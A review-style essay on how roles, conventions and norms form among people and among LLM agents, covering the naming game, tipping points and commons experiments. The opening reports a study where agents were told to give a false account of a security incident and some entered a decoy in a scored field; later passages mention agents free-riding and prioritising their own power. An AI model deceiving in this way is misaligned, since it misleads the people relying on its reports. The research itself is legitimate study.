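Developers train models to follow rules such as honesty, but a role can require a model to break them. In ten security scenarios, Shekkizhar and colleagues gave one agent a private memo telling it not to name the true cause of an incident and to tell a false story instead. Another agent held the only evidence of the true cause. The scoring penalized reports that repeated the false story.

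The memo told agents to withhold the cause and to tell a false story, and only the second demand clearly conflicts with honesty. Many legitimate roles require silence. A lawyer, for instance, can't disclose a client's privileged documents. An agent could therefore refuse to name the cause without telling the false story. Some agents filed inconsistent records. One agent named the right computer in the text but entered a decoy in the scored field. This could be a compromise between the memo and the model's training, or just a mistake. Researchers could test this by running the same scenario without the memo and checking whether the decoy still appeared.

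### Three explanations of role-following

People or programs might follow a role because they imitate a stereotype of it, because they obey instructions, or because they identify with a group and want to advance its cause. Different things should change their behaviour depending on which explanation is correct.

| Explanation | New title, same instructions | Same title, new instructions | Same title and instructions, stronger tie to the group |
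|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a stereotype | Large change | Little change | Little change |
| Obedience | Little change | Large change | Little change |
| Identification | Change if the title alters which group the agent feels part of | Change if the instructions alter what the group stands for | Large change |

For people, the 1979 study is the best evidence against imitation as a full explanation, because behaviour changed with the training while the title stayed the same. The BBC guards, who had a title but no advice, are further evidence against it. Obedience isn't a full explanation either, since the reluctant Stanford guard resisted direct instructions and another recruit quit after the briefing because he objected to the harassment he expected.

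In the 1960s, Stanley Milgram ran experiments in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. According to later work by Haslam and colleagues, participants in both the original studies and subsequent versions went along only to the extent that they identified with the experimenter and his science. They identified with him more when he said that the experiment required them to continue than when he ordered them to. If they had simply been obeying, a direct order should have worked at least as well.

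The prison studies are less decisive on this point. The BBC prisoners' growing identification fits the theory, but they filled in the questionnaires each morning, after the previous day's events. Success against the guards may have made them feel like a group as much as feeling like a group helped them succeed. At Stanford, one guard wrote that the experiment was important and that being "guard-like" was part of it. He may have identified with the researchers' cause or just done what he thought they wanted.

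The leads' behaviour suggests that LLM agents follow instructions more than the stereotype of a role. If the title of lead had been enough to make them consult their colleagues, they would have done so whether or not the task mentioned those colleagues. The evidence isn't conclusive, because naming the colleague who holds a document also gives the agent useful information. A direct test could copy the 1979 study by pairing a title with duties that contradict its stereotype. For example, a prompt could tell the hospital's inspector to assume that every cart is safe unless two porters complain. An agent that still searched for faults would be following the stereotype.

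Identification is much harder to test in an LLM agent than in a person. The BBC researchers asked people whether they felt strong ties with the guards. A model that was only imitating a guard would probably answer yes, because a guard in a story would. Researchers could instead give two agents the same title and instructions, but add a history of working with the team to one agent's memory. If that agent did more for the team than the other, the result would fit identification, but it could also mean that the model had learned from its training text how loyal colleagues behave.

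## Norms and conventions that evolve without being chosen

Roles are usually assigned, but many conventions develop without anyone choosing them. Twitter's early users tried many ways to mark messages they were passing on, and "RT" and "via" eventually became dominant, as Baronchelli recounts in *The emergence of consensus* (2018). Both began among active, well-connected users, so some people had more influence than others, but nobody made the choice for everyone.

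Groups can negotiate their rules, but a convention can also spread without negotiation. Members meet a few others at a time and adjust to what those others do, without aiming at a result for the whole group.

### Adaptive play

In "The Evolution of Conventions" (1993), the economist H. Peyton Young described a process he called *adaptive play*. Agents meet in pairs and know only a little about what has happened recently. Before each meeting, an agent does the following:

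1. It draws a random sample of recent meetings.
2. It chooses the action that would have done best, on average, against the choices in that sample.
3. Occasionally, it makes a mistake and does something else.

Suppose porters and carts meet in the corridor, and each samples five of the other side's last ten choices. Left and right work equally well, and at first the record is mixed. A porter whose sample contains three or more carts that kept right will keep right too. That choice enters the porters' record, so carts become slightly more likely to draw samples in which most porters kept right. Chance can favour left or right, but a run of either makes more of the same likely. Once both sides have kept right in all of the last ten meetings, every sample will show only that, and both will continue to keep right unless someone makes a mistake.

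Mistakes determine which convention lasts in the long run. Suppose again that two agents get 2 each if both keep left, 1 each if both keep right, and 0 if they block each other. The porter's best reply depends on how many of the five sampled carts kept left.

| Carts that kept left, out of five | Average payoff from left | Average payoff from right | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Right |
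| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Right |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Left |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | Left |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | Left |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | Left |

If everyone keeps right and one cart goes left by mistake, nothing changes, because no porter's sample can contain more than one cart on the left. If two carts make this mistake within ten meetings, a porter may sample both and keep left. Once a couple of porters have done so, carts may sample the porters' choices and keep left too. Everyone can then switch to the left without any further mistakes.

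Switching back is harder because, when everyone keeps left, a porter has reason to keep right only after sampling at least four carts that kept right, which takes four mistakes. If each choice has a 1 per cent chance of being a mistake, two given choices are both mistakes one time in 10,000, while four are all mistakes one time in 100 million. Over a long enough period, porters therefore keep left almost all the time. If the two conventions were equally good, three mistakes would be enough to leave either, so neither would have an advantage.

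The convention that lasts isn't always the best one for everyone. Suppose two hunters get 3 each if both hunt a stag, a hare hunter always gets 2, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. With samples of five, two mistakes are enough to end stag hunting, because a stag hunter who expects three partners in five to turn up averages only 1.8. Ending hare hunting takes four mistakes, so the hunters hunt hares most of the time. Game theorists call hare hunting the *risk-dominant* choice, meaning it is the better bet when the other player is equally likely to do either. Young proved that in two-player games with two conventions, adaptive play favours the risk-dominant one in the long run, provided that agents sample a small enough part of the record.

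A group can take an extremely long time to reach its long-run convention. If each porter sampled 50 choices, 17 carts would have to stray before anyone had a reason to stop keeping right, and the hospital might close before that happened. According to Baronchelli, groups converge slowly on the risk-dominant choice when everyone meets everyone, so what a group does depends largely on where it started. When agents meet only a small, tightly connected set of neighbours, a few mistakes can change a whole neighbourhood, so the long-run prediction is more useful.

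### The naming game

The *naming game*, a model that Baronchelli helped to develop, requires even less of agents than adaptive play, in which they have to compare payoffs. Each agent starts with an empty list of names for some object. At each step, two agents meet, and one says a name picked at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer's list contains that name, both agents delete all their other names. Otherwise, the hearer adds it.

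Suppose three porters are naming an unmarked storeroom. Ana calls it "the annex" when talking to Ben, who has never heard the name and learns it. Carl then calls it "the depot", so Ben now knows two names. When Ben next meets Ana, he happens to say "annex". She knows that name, so both keep it, and Ben forgets "depot". Carl is now the only one who uses "depot". He could still pass it on, but "annex" is more likely to become the shared name.

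When only two names, A and B, are left in a large population, the one with the early lead wins. Some agents know only A, some know only B and some know both. When an agent who knows only A meets one who knows both, each is equally likely to speak. If the first speaks, it says A and both keep only A. If the second speaks, it says A half the time, with the same result, and B half the time, which leaves both agents knowing both names. The meeting therefore has a three in four chance of adding an agent who knows only A and a one in four chance of removing one. Such meetings happen more often as more agents know only A, so an early lead for A tends to grow.

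In simple copying, by contrast, one agent in each pair just adopts the other's name. When an agent using A meets one using B, either name is equally likely to gain, so a name that 60 per cent of agents use has a 60 per cent chance of taking over. Baronchelli attributes the difference to how many meetings it takes to change the name an agent uses. In the naming game, an agent who knows only A needs at least two meetings, rather than one, to end up knowing only B.

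Naming-game agents have no beliefs about what others expect, so they don't have a convention in Lewis's full sense. Their shared name fits Millikan's definition better, because they reproduce it from precedent and another name would have worked just as well.

### Norms that need enforcing

Unlike a shared name, a norm of stopping for blood samples burdens those who follow it, so it needs further support. In "An Evolutionary Approach to Norms" (1986), Robert Axelrod used a computer simulation to ask whether punishment could provide that support.

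Axelrod gave each of 20 players two traits, *boldness* and *vengefulness*. In each generation, every player had four opportunities to defect, or break the norm. Each opportunity came with a known chance, S, that any given player would see the offence, and a player defected if its boldness was greater than S. The offender gained 3 points and everyone else lost 1 point each. Any player who saw the offence punished it with a probability equal to that player's vengefulness. When this happened, the offender lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2. Players who scored well above average left two offspring and those well below average left none, with occasional random changes in the offspring's traits.

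In Axelrod's simulation, a player who defects gains 3 points but loses 9 for each of the 19 other players who sees the offence and punishes it. If S is the chance that each player sees it and V is the average vengefulness, the offender can expect 3 − 9 × 19 × S × V points. Defecting therefore raises a player's expected score only when S × V is below 1/57. When V is one half, S must be below 3.5 per cent, so bold players do badly. But punishers lose 2 points each time and gain nothing directly, so less vengeful players do better and vengefulness declines. When V has fallen to 0.02, defecting raises the expected score at nearly nine opportunities out of ten. Only one of the five runs ended with even a partly established norm. In two others, players were very bold and hardly ever punished anyone.

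Axelrod then added a *metanorm*, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. A player who saw an offence and let it pass could now lose 9 points to each of the 18 remaining players, again with probability S × V. The expected loss is 162 × S × V points. Punishing the offence loses the player 2 points, so it is the better option when S × V is above 1/81. In all five runs with the metanorm, vengefulness stayed high and boldness stayed low.

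By the same calculation, whether agents do better by punishing depends heavily on how vengeful the population is at the start. If average vengefulness is one half, as it roughly was in the first generation, letting an offence pass is worse than punishing it unless hardly anyone could have noticed. If average vengefulness is 0.01, S × V can never reach 1/81, so punishing is never the better choice. Axelrod accepted that the metanorm works only under favourable initial conditions. It can therefore protect an established norm more easily than it can create one.

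The metanorm also has to be enforced, which could require punishing those who don't punish the non-punishers, and so on without end. Axelrod avoided this endless series by having a single trait control both kinds of punishment. A courier in his simulation could not report colleagues who refused to stop while ignoring colleagues who failed to report them. If the simulation had allowed this, such couriers would have avoided the burden of enforcing the metanorm without being penalized, and they would probably have spread and weakened it.

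In "Appearances Can Be Deceiving" (2005), José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo reprogrammed Axelrod's simulation and found that its results were fragile. They could get the opposite results by running the model for longer, changing some parameters slightly, or replacing some of Axelrod's arbitrary assumptions, such as how successful players reproduce. Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations were too few to show this. The simulation still clearly describes how enforcement could sustain itself, but it isn't good evidence that enforcement would arise and last. Enforcement can also sustain norms that help nobody. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilize almost any behaviour if people who don't punish are punished too.

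### Experiments with people

*The spontaneous emergence of conventions* (Centola and Baronchelli, 2015) tested the naming game's predictions on groups of up to 96 people. In each round, two neighbours in a network saw the same human face and typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Afterwards they saw only each other's answers, and the computer paired them with other neighbours. The face never changed, and nobody got a reward for agreement across the whole group.

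The whole group came to use a single name when anyone could meet anyone, but different neighbourhoods settled on different names when people met only those near them in a spatial network. The naming game predicts both results. On a grid, neighbours quickly agree on a name, and the local names then compete along the borders. A hospital where porters rarely leave their own floors could end up with a different convention on each floor, even though everyone would prefer a single one.

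More information doesn't necessarily help a convention form. Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, had pairs of people play a colour-matching game originally designed for baboons. Pairs developed arbitrary rankings of the colours that determined which of any two they chose. They took longer to develop a ranking when they knew more about the task or could see their partner's screen. When an experienced player later got a new partner, the new pair formed a ranking faster, but it was not the experienced player's old one.

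An established convention can also change without the majority deciding to change it. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, let ten online groups settle on a name for a person in a picture. Players gained 10 cents when the names they gave matched and lost 10 cents when they didn't. Confederates of the researchers, whom the other players couldn't identify, then began using a different name and never gave it up. They got the rest of the group to switch whenever they made up at least 25 per cent of it, and never when they made up 21 per cent or less.

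The researchers had predicted a tipping point of about 25 per cent from a model close to adaptive play. In the model, each agent remembers a limited number of recent meetings and uses the name that came up most often in them. This rule correctly predicted about 80 per cent of players' choices. When agents remembered 12 meetings, the model's tipping point in large populations was 24.2 per cent.

A committed quarter of the group can overturn a convention even when everyone else follows the majority, because chance gives some agents an unrepresentative memory. An agent that remembers 12 meetings switches to the new name if it met that name in at least seven of them. If a quarter of the group is committed to the new name and everyone else still uses the old one, an agent meets the new name in three of 12 meetings on average, but about one memory in 70 contains it seven or more times. Agents who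 switch make the new name more common, so others become more likely to follow. If only a tenth of the group is committed, the figure is about one memory in 20,000, and the few agents who switch soon switch back. The committed minority has the same effect as mistakes in adaptive play, except that its members always deviate in the same direction.

The tipping point can be higher or lower than 25 per cent. In simulations by Centola and colleagues, it rose to 40 per cent when agents remembered 100 meetings, because chance streaks matter less in a long memory. It fell below 10 per cent when agents valued the new convention twice as much as the old one. The original naming game, in which agents keep lists instead of counting, has a tipping point of around 10 per cent. The experiment had only ten groups, and its players had no attachment to the name they were giving up. People who think a convention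 is right, or who would be punished for leaving it, might be much less willing to switch.

The threshold also depends on how long one waits. Shymanski and colleagues simulated simple agents that follow the local majority and found that, in many settings, a committed minority always won eventually, so they measured how long it took. The minority won much faster when its members swapped places with their neighbours, because they kept reaching agents who had met only the old convention.

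### Conventions among LLM agents

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced the human participants with LLM agents. Most groups had 24 agents, all running on the same model (Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet). In each meeting, two agents each chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included its last five meetings but didn't mention the larger group.

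With each of the four models, groups came to agree on one letter. For three of the models, this took no more than 15 rounds, where a round gives each agent about one turn. A group of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did agents who could choose from all 26 letters.

Some letters won much more often than others. When the only options were Q and M, agents with no history chose each about half the time, but M won all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, and 36 of 40 with Llama 2. With Claude it won 26 of 40, though a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in 12. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a *collective bias* and trace it to how agents respond to their histories. After two failed meetings in which it had played M and then Q, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 85 per cent of the time. When it had played Q and then M, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time.

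According to the paper, collective bias can emerge from individually unbiased agents. This is slightly misleading, since the agents are unbiased only when they have no history, and testing a single agent with several different histories would reveal the bias. Still, a developer who checked only an agent's first choice would miss it.

The bias also affected how many committed agents were needed to overturn a convention. The table shows the smallest number that succeeded against an established M (the letter that tended to win) and against an established Q.

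| Model | Agents in group | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Only Claude came close to the human figure. With Llama 2, committed agents had to make up two thirds of the group to overturn M. With Llama 3.1, groups that started out agreeing on Q abandoned it without any committed agents. The Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five, so part of the difference between models may come from memory.

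### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions were spontaneous. They point out that the experiment's code contained the naming game's rule of keeping only the name that last matched, which makes it unsurprising that agents repeated successful names. Their more serious objection is that the models' training data probably included research on coordination games, so the agents might be reproducing published results instead of working out a convention themselves.

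To test this, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the game resembled, what to do after a success and how it would end. Most of the models recognized a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. They were worse at predicting the overall outcome, though many got that right too.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original researchers argue that agreement within one pair doesn't explain agreement across a population. If every pair stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would stick to different letters and the group would never agree. The researchers also asked models whether the prompt described a single opponent or a whole population, and the models always answered that it described a single opponent. The models therefore didn't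 seem to connect the prompt with the literature on naming games, which mostly concerns populations.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue that a group following a memorized script would have kept its established letter instead of giving in to a committed minority. This is good evidence that the agents respond to what they encounter, but weaker evidence against leakage. A model could have learned from the literature to adjust to recent partners, and the human tipping experiment was public years before these models existed. Collective bias is harder to explain by leakage, because no published study would have taught a model to favour M over Q after one particular pair of failures.

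The disagreement is partly about what the experiment is for. If LLM agents learned how to coordinate from studies of people, then behaving like the people in those studies is not independent evidence about human societies. But if a hospital's delivery carts ran on such models and all came to keep right, the hospital would have a working convention, even if the carts had learned to coordinate from such studies. People also learn about coordination from others, and Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts.

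### Memory and network shape

Later experiments show that agreement depends heavily on what agents remember and whom they meet. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) had groups of ten agents choose among ten made-up labels. When agents saw no record of past meetings, none of the 45 runs ended in agreement. When they could see their last three or ten meetings, all 90 runs reached full agreement at some point, and 76 ended in it. Most of the other 14 runs used a single model, Qwen2.5-14B, which often lost agreement after reaching it. A smaller and a larger model from the same family kept it every time, so size alone doesn't explain the failure.

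Saab and Abdallah also varied how the software paired agents in groups that mixed four models. When it paired only agents with similar preferences, 21 of the 126 runs with memory ended in agreement. Giving the same active agents random partners raised this to 31, and spreading the same number of meetings more evenly across the group raised it to 78. So a dispatcher program that always paired carts with similar preferences could keep them divided without anyone intending it.

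Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in eight networks where every agent had exactly three neighbours. Four were decentralized, with short paths between any two agents, and the other four were more centralized or divided into clusters. Across 432 runs, the effect of memory on how quickly a group settled depended on the network.

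| Network | Meetings before settling, memory of 2 | Meetings before settling, memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 419 | 615 |
| Centralized or clustered | 926 | 190 |

Settling here means that the number of competing letters stops changing much, even if several remain. In clustered networks, agents with long memories quickly became loyal to their neighbourhood's letter, and several letters survived. Longer memory left more competing letters in both kinds of network. Agents who linked different neighbourhoods matched their partners less often than others did, because they kept meeting agents with different habits. If other agents behave like these, a designer who wants one convention for the whole group can help by keeping memories short and connecting agents across clusters.

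Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared two explanations of how individual agents chose. Agents might repeat whatever had worked for them, or they might count their partners' recent choices and respond to the most likely one, a rule game theorists call *fictitious play*. Fictitious play fitted their choices better at every memory length. It is close to the rule in Young's adaptive play, so his model may describe these LLM agents quite well.

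If researchers know how a single agent responds, they may be able to predict what a group will do. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied agents deciding whether to share social media posts, with no reward for matching others. They measured how one agent responded to different numbers of contacts who had shared a post, and used the results to predict when posts would spread through a network. Predictions based only on the proportion of contacts who had shared went wrong, because the number mattered too. An agent almost never shared a post after 2 of its 10 contacts had done so, but when 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The experiment used one small model whose agents had no memory, so the method still needs testing on conventions, where an agent's history matters.

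### How closely do LLM groups resemble human ones?

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 12 models through several classic experiments, including the naming game with 24 agents and ten names. Ten of the models usually formed a convention, as people do, but often without visible negotiation. Six models reached one within 50 meetings, the earliest the test could detect it, whereas a standard naming-game simulation took a median of 2,076 meetings.

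All the agents had seen the same names in the same order, and in the five fastest models with surviving records, they had picked the first name on the list from the start. When each agent got its own random order, these five models took longer to agree, between 75 and 129 meetings, but still settled on the same name as before. Agents running on the same model apparently begin with a shared preference for certain names, much as Schelling's respondents converged on Grand Central Station, and then need only a little adjustment to reach full agreement. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their letters from the beginning, so list order can't explain their results.

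In one run with the model Qwen3-32B, six committed agents out of 24 overturned an established name in 162 meetings, or about 13 or 14 per agent. Bin Tareaf chose this run as an illustration, and although its committed minority of 25 per cent matches the human result, the wider results don't. Of the seven models for which the study could estimate a tipping point, two tipped at 20 per cent and five needed 30 per cent or more, so none fell within the human range of 21 to 25 per cent. In two other models, even a committed minority of 40 per cent failed. The estimates are rough, because each is the smallest share tested that won at least half the time.

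Enforcement differed from the human pattern even more. In a game where four agents contributed to a common fund, Bin Tareaf let them spend points to take points from one another. This option raises contributions among people, but it lowered the LLM agents' final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions fell furthest in the models whose agents spent the most points on punishment. Axelrod's problem was that too few players would give up points to punish others. Most of these agents did so readily, but their targets didn't contribute more in response. All 12 models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so larger models may behave differently.

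None of this work fully answers the leakage objection. Agents without memory failed to agree, even on made-up labels, which shows that they were not all reciting the same memorized answer. But they could still have learned from the literature how to use a history once they had one. Fictitious play is both a sensible strategy and a standard textbook one, so finding that agents follow something like it doesn't show where they learned it.

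The results from Bin Tareaf weaken both sides of the dispute. Whether a model could name an experiment did not predict how it behaved, so asking models what they recognize is a poor test of leakage. But some behaviour did look memorized. In one bargaining game, the rules were changed so that rejecting an offer earned 40 points, which made it worth rejecting anything lower. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, a cutoff close to the one people use under the usual rules. Barrie and Törnberg had suggested a stricter test, using a game that no model could have seen in training. But the 2026 experiments on conventions all used some version of the naming game, which has been in the literature for decades.

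## Conventions chosen by deliberation, and what deliberation cannot settle

A group can choose a convention deliberately instead of waiting for one to evolve. At 4:50 on the morning of 3 September 1967, the few vehicles on Sweden's roads stopped, crossed from the left to the right, and waited until five o'clock to drive on. Parliament had decided on the change in 1963, although 83 per cent of voters had rejected it in a referendum in 1955. Driving on the right is as much a convention in Sweden as anywhere else, because each driver keeps right because they expect others to.

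Some conventions evolved and others were chosen, and the same is true of social norms.

| | Evolved | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Marking forwarded messages with "RT" on Twitter | Driving on the right in Sweden since 1967 |
| Social norm | Giving up a bus seat to an older passenger | A Swiss village's limit on grazing |

In 1517 Törbel, the village Elinor Ostrom made famous, had a rule that barred its citizens from sending more cows to the shared alpine pasture than they could feed over the winter. Any household would have gained by sending one more, so the rule was not a convention. The village also wrote it down and fined offenders, so it was close to a law.

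Many authors include a rule's origin in its definition. *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems* (Cordova, Taverner and colleagues, 2024) lists a spontaneous origin among the characteristics of conventions, which would exclude the Swedish one. Bădică and colleagues, by contrast, write that older multi-agent systems coordinated through "pre-defined social conventions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls social norms the unplanned result of interaction, which would exclude Törbel's. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* separates norms from conventions by whether people expect sanctions, which allows either to be planned or spontaneous.

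### A designer, a vote or a negotiation

A designer can choose a group's rules. In "On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies" (1995), the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz considered robots that move around a grid, each with its own destinations. A *social law* bans certain moves in certain places. It is useful if every robot that obeys it can still reach its goals, whatever the others do within the law. Their simplest example sends all the robots around a one-way loop that passes through every cell. If every robot advances one cell at each step, none collide and each eventually reaches its destination. But on a ten-by-ten grid, a robot whose destination is the cell just behind it has to travel 99 steps, while a robot alone on the grid with no law would never need more than 18.

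Finding a good law is hard because robots collide if it bans too little and can't reach their destinations if it bans too much. A ten-by-ten grid has 360 possible moves between neighbouring cells, and a law can allow or ban each one, so there are 2³⁶⁰ possible laws, or roughly 10¹⁰⁸. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A designer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

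Haynes, Luck and colleagues, in *Engineering the emergence of norms*, cite this difficulty as a reason to let agents develop their own patterns first. The designer then detects a pattern, judges whether it is beneficial, and encourages or discourages it. For example, a hospital could watch which side its carts tend to keep to and paint lanes to match. This convention would be partly evolved and partly chosen, so the table's columns are the ends of a scale.

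A vote is a good way to choose a convention, because the losers usually have a reason to go along with the result. Suppose 18 of 30 couriers prefer to keep left and 12 prefer to keep right. Each gets 2 for passing on the preferred side, 1 for passing on the other, and 0 for being blocked. Once the majority has chosen left and everyone knows it, a minority courier gets 1 by keeping left and almost nothing by keeping right. Swedes who had opposed the switch were in the same position at five o'clock that morning. There were 125 reported traffic accidents the following Monday, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays.

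Negotiation allows solutions that a vote between two options leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets a payoff of 2 if they meet at their own favourite, 1 if they meet at the other restaurant, and 0 if they miss each other. If they choose independently, there is an equilibrium in which each goes to their favourite two thirds of the time. This treats them equally, but they often miss each other, and their average payoff is only two thirds. If they agree to follow a single coin toss, they always meet and average 1.5. Neither gains by ignoring the result, because the other will follow it and they would miss each other. Traffic lights similarly give all drivers a common signal.

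### Preventing violations or punishing them

Whoever chooses a rule must also decide whether anyone should be able to break it. Programmers call it *regimentation* when software blocks every violation. *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) compares several systems, including AMELI and 2OPL. AMELI controls the messages that agents exchange and blocks forbidden ones. 2OPL lets the programmer either block an action or allow it and impose a sanction afterwards.

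Blocking violations turns a rule into something like a physical limit. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can be mistaken about such a limit but can't violate it. Where violations are possible, the *norm-aware* agents that Alechina and colleagues describe accept the sanction when obeying would prevent them from achieving an important goal.

Suppose the hospital closes a ward to carts during visiting hours and fines offenders 4 points, and the inspector notices half of all violations. The expected fine is 2 points, so a norm-aware cart that would gain 1 point by delivering linen early stays out, but one that would gain 10 by delivering an antidote goes in. A locked door would stop both carts. The lock is clearly better if the rule keeps steel carts away from an MRI scanner, because the magnet could pull a cart across the room and no fine would undo the damage.

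Prevention also requires the designer to foresee the exceptions. Haynes and colleagues add that a large open system may lack the resources to monitor every agent, and that rigid control can stop agents from solving problems the designer didn't foresee. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, likewise argue that hard constraints limit which actions an optimizing agent can consider, and may exclude the best one. Someone therefore has to keep reviewing the constraints.

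### Can people agree on a norm?

There is a simple argument that deliberation can create a convention but not a social norm. A convention needs only shared expectations, and a public announcement can supply those. Before Sweden switched to driving on the right, a driver who moved over alone would have crashed. The announcement changed what all drivers expected of each other at once, and self-interest was then enough to keep them on the right. A norm also needs people to have a motive to follow it when they would gain by breaking it. In the earlier game about giving way, a porter who believes an announcement that everyone will stop gets 2 by stopping and 3 by pressing on, so the announcement only makes pressing on more attractive.

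Duelling seems to support the argument. Haynes and colleagues recall that army officers broke the law against duelling because their fellow officers considered it an obligation to duel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ryan Muldoon similarly argues that there is no simple way to change a social norm on purpose, as there is to change a law.

But governments have sometimes succeeded in changing attitudes by changing the law. American states legalized gay marriage at different times, which let researchers compare attitudes before and after. Leibo and colleagues cite a study that did this, by Ofosu and others (2019), as evidence that legalization itself changed attitudes. The same study found that bias against gay people rose in states where gay marriage became legal only through a federal ruling, which suggests that who makes a decision affects whether people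 come to accept it.

The end of footbinding in China looks like a stronger counterexample. The political scientist Gerry Mackie describes in "Ending Footbinding and Infibulation" (1996) how reformers, from the 1870s, organized associations whose members publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise ensured that unbound daughters could find husbands within the association. An association needed only enough members to provide matches for one another, which could be far fewer than a majority. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural district south of Beijing, the practice fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and almost zero by 1919.

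The pledges were not the only cause of footbinding's decline. The new republic banned the practice in 1912, and the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates have argued that it declined as factories replaced the hand spinning that kept girls sitting at home. Footbinding is also a weak test of the argument if, as Mackie holds, it was a convention that each family wanted to abandon provided that enough others did. A family that could count on the others to keep their pledges had little reason to break its own. The pledges show that people can end a terrible convention by discussing it and agreeing to stop, which is closer to what Sweden did than to agreeing on a rule that people have reason to break.

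Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested agreements that people had a reason to break. In "Covenants with and without a Sword" (1992), groups of eight repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 points per token, and a shared resource. If the group put X tokens into the resource, each token there earned 23 − 0.25X points. The group's gain over the safe investment was X(18 − 0.25X), which peaks at 324 points when X is 36. Self-interested players would each invest 8 tokens in the resource, making X 64 and reducing the gain to 128 points, or 39 per cent of the maximum.

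Keeping an agreement in this game means giving up a larger gain. If all eight players invest 4.5 tokens, each gains about 40 points. A player who secretly invests 20 while the others keep the agreement gains about 102. The figures below are for players who had 25 tokens each.

| What players could do | Share of the maximum gain | After subtracting fines and the fees for imposing them |
|---|---|---|
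| Neither talk nor punish | 21% | 21% |
| Punish only | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once, with punishment imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, with punishment the group chose to adopt | 93% | 90% |

A single discussion without penalties more than doubled the groups' gains, which suggests that deliberation can create a norm, although players still broke their agreements about a quarter of the time. Punishment without discussion left groups worse off than having neither, because players spent so much on fining one another. Groups that talked and then adopted a system of fines did best and broke their agreements only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for groups that could have adopted fines but declined. This last comparison is less reliable because the groups chose whether to adopt fines, and the more cooperative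 ones may have been readier to do so. Each condition also had only a handful of groups.

The argument is therefore right about bare announcements but wrong about deliberation, which can include promises and a plan for dealing with cheats. According to Bicchieri, discussion works because it leads people to make promises, which activates an existing norm of promise-keeping. That would explain why talk works without penalties, and it suggests that talk should work less well among people who don't trust one another's word.

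### LLM agents that make rules

Researchers have begun to run similar tests with LLM agents. "Cooperate or Collapse" (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one, GovSim. In one version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the limit. The agents can take 10 tons each month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 40 and recovers to 80, then falls to 20 and recovers to 40, which is less than the 60 tons they want in the third month. Of 15 models, all but the most powerful failed to sustain the resource, and the highest survival rate was below 54 per cent. Agents overused the resource more when they couldn't talk. Discussion let them agree on a quota, but they had no penalties to enforce it.

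In Project Sid, another simulation from 2024, agents in the video game Minecraft lived under a constitution that included a tax and that they could vote to amend. van Duijn and colleagues report that the agents followed collectively adopted rules such as taxation, but caution that the models' training data probably contained many descriptions of such behaviour.

In 2025, *Corrupted by Reasoning* had LLM agents choose between two groups before contributing to a common fund. Members of one group could reward and punish one another, while the other group had no sanctions. When people played such a game in a 2006 experiment, only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first, but more than 90 per cent had joined it by the end. The LLM agents varied much more. Some conventional models kept cooperation high, while models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1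 series, often contributed little and relied on others. Evidently, letting agents choose a good institution does not ensure that they will support it.

In *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025), agents deliberated, passed laws and held elections during simulated crises. They put their own power ahead of public welfare less often when they had a written charter and a mediator guided their debates. The researchers supplied both, so the result is better evidence about how to design a legislature than about what agents would set up for themselves.

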